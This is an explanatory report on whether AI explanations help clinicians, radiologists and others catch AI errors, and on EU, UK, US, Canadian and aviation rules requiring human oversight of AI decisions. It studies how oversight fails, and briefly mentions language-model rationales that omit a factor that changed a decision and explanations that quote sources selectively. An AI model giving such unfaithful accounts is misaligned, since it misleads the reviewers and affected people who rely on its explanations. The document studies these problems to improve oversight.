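The best-known hospital trial tested whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI's systematic errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, then saw three predictions from an ordinary AI and three from a systematically biased one. About half also saw image-based explanations.

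Alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations therefore seem to have reduced the harm by about two points, but the 95% confidence interval for that effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A modest benefit is possible, but even at the top of that range, the biased AI would still have lowered accuracy by about four points.

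Unlike the written explanations in the skin experiment, these explanations did not make clinicians more vulnerable to wrong answers. They may have given clinicians too little information. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so many would not have known what to look for in the image.

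Other research on medical images suggests the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. Some of the eight measured whether people understood, trusted or liked the explanations, but these measures don't show whether the explanations helped people catch errors.

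### An answer that someone can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that many explanations fail because they don't do this. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Someone who sees only this answer has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a route.

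Most explanations describe what influenced the AI instead. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens with praise and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI wrongly classifies it as positive and highlights the praise. The praise did influence the answer, but the explanation leaves out the sentence that shows the mistake. By contrast, if the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check the answer.

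An explanation that only describes the AI's reasoning can mislead people by giving a credible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review. It may also give a bad reason for a right answer, and then the person either rejects the answer or has to solve the problem from scratch.

This account departs from the usual demand that explanations faithfully describe how the AI reached its decision. An auditor looking for religious discrimination needs to know what produced a decision, but someone checking an AI's route through a maze only needs to know whether the route is valid. A complete list of a large model's numerical weights would be perfectly faithful but useless for checking one answer.

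Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld were sorting results that were already known, and they had no separate measure of how easy each answer was to check. A fairer test would classify the explanations before anyone ran the experiment.

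#### When checking is cheaper than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) came closer to such a test because they predicted when explanations would help before running most of their experiments. They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong, so many will accept the AI's answer if checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task.

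Across five studies, 731 online workers chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five. In the first study, half the workers also saw the AI's route highlighted, and a wrong route always passed through a wall. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50-by-50 squares), and an exploratory analysis found that it raised overall accuracy there too. It made no clear difference in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes.

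The form of the explanation also affected overreliance. When the researchers wrote out the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), overreliance was no lower than with no explanation, presumably because tracing the directions through the maze was slow. When they coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance.

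These results refine Fok and Weld's account. For an explanation to help, it has to make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task, and the reviewer needs a reason to check. An insurer that asks its doctors to approve denials as fast as possible gives them no reason to check, however good the explanations are.

The blue line is less practical than it looks, because software that can detect that its own route crosses a wall could reject the route without human review. Every wrong answer in the mazes also came with visible proof that it was wrong, which medical and legal work seldom offers. A model's explanation of a mistaken diagnosis, for example, may contain no obvious error.

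#### Why a normal result is hard to explain

Even with the maze, a route drawn by the AI can show that there is a way out, but not that there is none. If the route crosses a wall, the person knows that it fails, but another route may still work. Similarly, a radiologist can judge a nodule that the software marks, but when the software classifies an X-ray as normal, there is no specific feature for an explanation to mark.

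Explanations are therefore better at helping people catch false positives than omissions. This is a problem for sampled review of chest X-rays, where only normal results take effect without approval, so the errors to catch are missed findings.

### Documents beside the AI's verdict

Fact-checking suits tests of explanations that people can verify, because source documents often settle the question. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online participants assess eight claims each, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, labelled each claim true or false and gave a percentage for its certainty. Its label was wrong for half of the claims.

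All participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. About a third also saw an explanation of the verdict that quoted the documents. Another third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, for example because the documents disagreed. The rest saw neither. Participants then chose to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research".

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
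|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Neither explanation passed the test. People who saw the explanation of the verdict accepted both right and wrong verdicts slightly more often, and people who saw the explanation of the uncertainty accepted both slightly less often, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts, which measures how well people told them apart, was 37 to 39 points in all three groups.

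Many people who had an explanation opened fewer documents and still judged the verdicts about as well, so the explanations may have saved them some reading, which could help a busy reviewer. But an explanation can quote a document accurately and leave out the sentence that contradicts it, and a reviewer who reads only the explanation would miss that sentence. Warren and colleagues warn about such selective quotation, which was easier to notice in their short documents than it would be in a long case file.

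The documents may have protected people from the persuasive effect that explanations had in the skin experiment, as Warren and colleagues suggest. Participants reported using the documents more than anything else on the page. But the experiment had no group without documents, so it did not measure what difference they made. The explanations also differed from those in the skin experiment, because they quoted sources instead of offering an independent-sounding argument.

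The choice participants faced also limits the result. "Do more research" is a cautious option, not a correction, and a person could choose it for a correct verdict without being mistaken. Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true or false, but in those early sessions people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. The early sessions suggest that a reviewer may hardly need the AI's explanation when the evidence is short and easy to consult.

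The clearest practical lesson is that evidence should appear beside the claim it concerns. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In their own study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Paid participants in a fact-checking study may be unusually diligent, but a bank could easily copy the arrangement by showing the relevant credit-file entries beside each recommended refusal.

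### Three formats for radiologists

The most relevant recent experiment in medicine compared ways of presenting a language model's diagnosis. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans, and typed the answer instead of choosing from a list.

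One group had no AI. Each of the other three saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation was correct.

| | Answer only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
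|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed it when right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed it when wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |

Only the step-by-step reasoning format produced a statistically significant gain over no AI. Its advantage was 7.2 points over the answer alone and 9.7 points over the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this format helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

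Their figures support that conclusion when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the answer alone. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw almost no explanation, but they followed correct diagnoses more often. This is a useful reduction in underreliance without a clear rise in overreliance, a better result than the written explanations achieved in the skin experiment. But it is not evidence that reading the reasoning helped radiologists catch more mistakes.

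Part of the gain also came from better answers. GPT-4 got one more case out of 20 right when asked to reason step by step than when asked for an answer alone. Since radiologists followed about 90% of right diagnoses, that could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The researchers tried to separate the effect of better answers from the effect of showing the reasoning. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the output was right, the reasoning still had an advantage. But it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the answer alone. They point out that this comparison drops the cases in which the AI's help mattered most.

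The result for the list is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. In three of those seven, the right one was further down, but radiologists still usually chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so doctors stop thinking about what it leaves out. A hospital that shows doctors a ranked list to keep them open-minded may therefore be making them less likely to consider alternatives.

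GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. None of the formats met Fok and Weld's standard, which is that people and AI together should outperform either alone. The cases came from a medical journal's picture quiz, so the radiologists couldn't examine the patient or consult earlier scans, which in practice might tell them something the model didn't know.

### Results that the account does not explain

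Fok and Weld's account fits the results for the heat maps, the highlighted beer reviews and the large mazes well. It can also explain why the lopsided mole misled people, if verification means checking the diagnosis and not just the statements offered in support of it. It fits the radiologists' results less well. Step-by-step reasoning gives a doctor more to check than a bare answer does, so on this account the radiologists should have accepted fewer wrong diagnoses when they were given the reasoning, but they did not. Perhaps following the reasoning took as much expertise and effort as making the diagnosis, but without a measure of that effort, this explanation is too easy to offer after the fact.

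The book reviews are another exception. Highlighting the words behind the AI's top answer raised accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong, although the highlights were no easier to verify than those on the beer reviews, where they did harm. Bansal and colleagues noticed that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were ones people seldom made. Workers received feedback after every review, so they may have seen the AI fail on easy cases and learned to ignore it. If so, their own skill protected them, and an explanation may do less harm to reviewers who already know the answer.

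Even when an explanation exposes every AI error, someone still has to find the correct answer, so accuracy depends heavily on that person's own skill at the task. Fok and Weld illustrate this with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Two people accept all its right answers and solve the remaining cases themselves. The one who is 80% accurate alone gets 82% of cases right, and the one who is 50% accurate alone gets 55%.

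They also object to judging reliance case by case, because it is sensible for a person to follow a far more accurate AI, even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong. That is a fair defence of the person's decision, but an organisation that pays for review to catch errors still has to count the errors that reviewers miss.

### Testing an explanation before relying on it

Much of this evidence comes from people who do not do the job in question. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Twenty of the studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Explanations and other interventions improved reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. The beer review, maze and fact-checking experiments in this section used online workers. Others used radiologists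 and physicians, but the explanations they read came from models now several generations old.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they also write better, which may make the remaining mistakes harder to spot. The AI was wrong in at least 16% of cases in every experiment with a reported error rate, so these experiments don't show how people read explanations when errors are rare.

An organisation can run the test itself by randomly showing or hiding the explanation for each planted error and for a set of outputs known to be right, then comparing acceptance rates. If reviewers accept 40% of wrong outputs without an explanation and 30% with one, the organisation would need about 700 reviews of wrong outputs, 350 with the explanation and 350 without, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 35 planted errors for each of 20 reviewers. It would need a similar number of right outputs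 to check that the explanation was not just making reviewers more suspicious of everything.

It could also test whether reviewers pay attention to an explanation's content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to do this. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons given for an AI's recommended insulin dose so that they no longer made sense, and did not tell the clinicians. If reviewers accept a recommendation as readily with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

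## What the law requires

When the bank in the loan example stops having staff approve every refusal and has them check a sample instead, its legal duties change too. Some laws require a person to oversee the system or make the decision. Others require the organisation to explain the decision, and several of those apply only if nobody judged the case before the decision took effect.

### An overseer who can disagree

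For "high-risk" systems, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides the duty of human review between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as credit scoring, hiring or public benefits. Others are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs outside certification.

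The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that the overseer be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness is a weak safeguard, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial followed many of the planted errors despite their AI training. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch or require anyone to measure it.

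The EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so reviewing a sample of outputs could be enough for some systems. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But where EU or national lawmakers consider this check disproportionate, they can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of these systems.

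The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers who have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". The article does not mention time, though a reviewer with twenty seconds per case could argue that support includes it. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. If the system helps to make decisions about people in one of the Annex III uses, deployers must tell those people.

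McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says how companies should do this or who the overseer should be. That is largely true so far, although the Commission must publish guidelines on both articles.

### What the EU has postponed

None of these duties for high-risk systems applied in early December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses, but the EU postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the new dates:

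| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products, such as X-ray software | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change to their design |

The exemption in the last row could matter for years. If a vendor sells one unit of a credit-scoring system before December 2027, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Vendors update AI products often, so many will probably lose the exemption, but the exemption gives them a reason to avoid large changes, including improvements.

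The AI Act's text refers to changes in a system's design, not in how people use it. A private bank that moved an old system from full to sampled review might therefore trigger no new duty under the Act, even though no one would check most refusals any more.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Organisations had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but they are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level of it.

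### When a reviewer counts

European data protection law already restricts some decisions in which no person really took part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

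A signature alone does not exempt a decision from this rule. European regulators have long said that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and that someone who routinely applies the system's output has no real influence on the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that the agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If a bank's officers nearly always follow such a score, the score may therefore legally count as the decision.

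The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now make most such decisions without meeting one of the three EU conditions, but they must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The regulator describes this as a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

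That regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which the Information Commission replaced in September 2026. Its draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that a meaningful reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
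- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this for every person before the decision takes effect. The draft says that ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

On this reading, sampled review counts as automated decision-making. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 loans a year and its officers check 1,000 of them after the letters have gone out. All 10,000 refusals are solely automated, including the 1,000 the officers checked. If the officers checked the 1,000 before the letters went out, the other 9,000 would still be solely automated. The guidance is not final, and the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming on 13 November 2026.

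Hospitals face a stricter rule because health data are special category data. A British hospital that let software clear X-rays on its own would need the patient's explicit consent or, in most cases, both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the practice. This assumes that clearing an X-ray counts as a significant decision, which seems likely because the ICO's examples include access to medical treatment.

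#### Reviewers who look only at the top of the list

The ICO tested employers' claims about human review when it examined AI tools that score job applicants. Most employers said the tools only supported their managers' decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees every applicant's answers with a red, amber or green score. The manager reads the green applications carefully, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked a button to reject each applicant.

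A manager who reads carefully only the applications that the software scored green is unlikely to notice a strong candidate it scored red. The ICO's approach has the advantage of judging human review separately for each applicant, so an employer can't defend the red rejections by pointing to its careful reading of the green applications.

British law uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. Even a review of 1.2 seconds, the time ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim, would give a human that opportunity.

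Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out token review, or to approve an arrangement that nobody has shown to work.

### Decisions that US law keeps for people

The United States has no general law like Article 22, but the Office of Management and Budget has instructed federal agencies on their own use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer.

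Agencies must test a high-impact AI system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

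M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum that had also told agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-influenced decision and, where practicable, to let them opt out of the AI in favour of a human. People who are not notified may not know they have an AI decision to appeal. M-25-21 is an instruction to agencies, and a claimant cannot sue to enforce it.

Several states have passed stronger rules for health insurance. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to process requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The AI tool must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making such a denial "wholly or partly".

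These laws treat mistaken approvals and mistaken denials differently. An insurer may let software approve a claim without review because a mistaken approval mostly costs money, while a mistaken denial can leave someone untreated.

A rule that a doctor must decide may change little if the doctor doesn't read the file. Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna allegedly denied claims in batches. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, addresses this more directly by requiring the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing denials in batches would be hard to defend under that wording, provided the regulator asks how long reviews take.

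State insurance laws also have limited reach. Federal law generally stops them from governing health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers insured through their jobs. Utah, by contrast, has waived some of its rules for prescriptions so that the Doctronic pilot could run.

### What a refused applicant must learn

Article 15 of the EU's GDPR lets someone who is subject to a solely automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her finances as too weak.

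The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

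If the agency believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse. The regulator or court then weighs the agency's interests against hers and decides how much she may see.

The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues found that a language model's written rationale can leave out a factor that changed the decision, so a bank that copied such rationales into its letters could easily breach this requirement. A counterfactual about debt could meet it, but the applicant in the earlier example would still not learn about the missed payments that were not hers.

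If an officer meaningfully reviews a refusal, the decision is no longer solely automated, so this right may not require the bank to explain the score that influenced the officer.

Article 86 of the AI Act would fill much of that gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that are based on the output of an Annex III system and significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even when a human makes the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively.

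It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), told consumers that the article would apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone the article, but it postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today would have to argue that a system can be high-risk before those rules apply. Even then, Article 86 would not help the man with the cough, because ordinary X-ray software is high-risk as a medical device and is not on the Annex III list.

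In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses a credit application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. These rules have no exception for models that are hard to explain.

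The official commentary on Regulation B, however, says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help applicants, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender could write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets her dispute errors in it.

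| | Applies if an officer reviewed the refusal? | What the refused loan applicant could learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | Usually not, if the review was meaningful | How her data produced the score, perhaps through a counterfactual |
| AI Act Article 86 | Yes | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit rules | Yes | That debt and missed payments were the main reasons |

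The American rules would probably help this applicant most. They do not depend on how carefully anyone reviewed her case, and they would lead her to the false entry in her credit file.

### Recommendations a clinician can review

In American medicine, an explanation can exempt software from regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes some clinical software out of the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it before sale. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

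- it does not analyse medical images or signals
- it displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional
- it lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that analyzes X-rays does not meet the first condition, even if it explains its results well. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug might meet all four.

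The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in guidance from January 2026, which replaced a 2022 version. For the fourth condition, it looks for a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it, how well it performed in validation and what information is missing for the patient. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to meet this condition, because the clinician would have no time to review this information.

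The main change was to relax enforcement for software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version treated a single, specific recommendation as a reason to regulate the software as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers of such software therefore don't have to add poor alternatives just to make a list. Spitzer and colleagues found, in an experiment with radiologists, that a list was no safer than a single recommendation.

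The fourth condition resembles Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if it lets someone verify the answer. But the FDA's test concerns what information clinicians receive, and developers do not have to show that this information helps clinicians reject more of the software's wrong recommendations. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did not help the radiologists reject more of its wrong diagnoses, so software could pass the FDA's test without making clinicians better at catching its mistakes.

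Under the exemption, the law no longer requires the FDA to review a product if a clinician can review its recommendation. Evidence that clinicians can actually review the recommendation is therefore most important where the law does not require that evidence.

### Duties that grow with impact or autonomy

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, grades systems by how much harm their decisions could do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead grades AI by how much of the deciding and acting it does.

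A Canadian department answers a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the result. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels, from Level I, for decisions that have little impact and are easy to reverse, to Level IV, for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects. The system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV people must intervene at set points and a person must make the final decision.

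A weakness of the scoring is that reported safeguards can remove the requirement for a person to make the decision. Level III starts just above 50% of the maximum impact score. If a department reports at least 80% of the possible safeguards, such as consultation and data checks, the assessment reduces the impact score by 15%. A system that scores 55% before this deduction would therefore drop to Level II, where the requirement does not apply. The safeguards may be useful, but the questionnaire does not measure whether they prevent as many errors as the person would have caught.

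EASA has three main levels, each with two parts:

| EASA level | What the AI does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers and organises information | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Suggests decisions or actions | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under direction | Can override everything |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Shares authority with the AI |
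| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Steps in only after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Cannot step in |

EASA asks for more evidence as the AI does more of the task, including evidence about how the system explains its outputs to pilots or air traffic controllers during operation. Its 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it does not set out in detail what would justify removing the pilot's authority. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning this kind of guidance into formal specifications. The AI Act leaves most aviation AI to this separate system, though the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing aviation rules.

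The two schemes demand very different things at their extremes:

| | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, human review | None before the decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Canada, explanation | A general account of common results, for example on a website | Specific reasons with each refusal |
| Canada, approval | No special approval | Approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |
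| EASA, human review | A person makes every decision | Nobody can override the AI |
| EASA, evidence | Closest to that for ordinary software | Not yet set out in detail |

A person's role grows at the higher levels of Canada's scale but shrinks at the higher levels of EASA's scale for aviation. The schemes are compatible because Canada uses its levels to judge whether a decision is too serious to leave to software, while EASA uses its levels to set what the developer has to prove before software can take over a task. A hospital planning its stage gates would need to consider both, since software that clears X-rays could have both a large impact and a high degree of autonomy.

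Canada's rule is based on the assumption that a human decision is safer where the stakes are highest. That is reasonable if the official has information the system lacks, or can talk to the person affected. If the official only reads the system's recommendation and signs it, decisions at the highest impact level may have the same errors as those at the lowest.

### Green's criticism of human oversight rules

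Ben Green made that objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and found that they relied on people in three ways. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful.

He argued first that people cannot do what these policies expect. In experiments he cited, people failed to recognise when an algorithm was wrong and often overrode it when it was right. He also argued that the policies let a government adopt a flawed or unsuitable algorithm on the grounds that a human will correct it. When the algorithm causes harm, he argued, the blame tends to fall on the official who used it, even if the agency and the vendor were responsible for the flaw.

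Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered his risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its method secret. In 2016, the state's Supreme Court allowed such scores at sentencing, partly because judges could weigh them against other information and disagree with them. The court required written warnings about the scores' limits, but it did not require evidence that judges who read the warnings could tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones.

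Green proposed moving the duty from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If the agency could not show that its reviewers catch errors, it would have to redesign the process or give up the algorithm.

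Existing law only partly regulates the use of AI for high-stakes decisions. Article 27 of the AI Act will require some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the assessment has to describe the human oversight measures, but a bank could describe its reviewers accurately without knowing how many errors they catch. Canada publishes its assessments, but the public does not vote on them.

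Green's first argument has held up well, but it is not true of all reviewers. People who were better than the AI at a task corrected many of its mistakes, as in the bird experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues described. His second argument applies most strongly to rules that require no further scrutiny once a person is present. The fourth FDA condition comes close to this, and so does Article 22 where a regulator accepts an organisation's description of its own reviewers.

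There is still a good case for keeping the duty to involve a person. Only a person can learn from a claimant that their payslips were wrong, or from a patient that they have stopped taking a drug, and act on information that no database contains. The duty also gives regulators something to enforce. British law treats a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, so the ICO could tell employers that their rejections were automated and that applicants were entitled to safeguards. Without the duty, those employers could have rejected applicants by software without owing them a human hearing.

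The objections to Green's alternative are mostly practical. Public approval works better for a benefits agency choosing one large system than for a hospital that updates its software several times a year, and he proposed it for governments, not private lenders or insurers. Approval would also take time, and in the meantime people would remain subject to the existing process, which may be worse.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that human oversight is unreliable but looks for the remedy in professionals' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected. She argues that professionals' ability to oversee AI depends on these relationships, and that AI may weaken them by making it seem unnecessary to ask a colleague. This theory would help explain why training individual reviewers achieves so little, but her essay does not test it.

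A legislature could keep the duty to have a human reviewer and still adopt Green's demand for evidence by requiring organisations to test their reviewers with planted errors and report the results. If an organisation's results were poor, its decisions would legally count as automated despite the reviewer, and the people affected would gain the right to an explanation and a fresh review. This would cost money, and organisations might plant errors that are too easy, so a regulator would have to choose or inspect them. Hospitals already submit to similar inspections of their equipment, and banks to similar inspections of their accounts.

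## How checking AI builds or erodes trust

A reviewer who catches most planted errors in a system's first month may catch far fewer a year later, even if the system has not changed. By then the reviewer has seen thousands of its outputs and formed an opinion of it. That opinion affects how carefully the reviewer checks, and therefore how many errors they find.

### Trust that matches the case

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A doctor may distrust an AI system but accept its answer for lack of time, or trust the system and not bother to open it.

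Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See illustrate too much trust with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system failed and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. They illustrate too little trust with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

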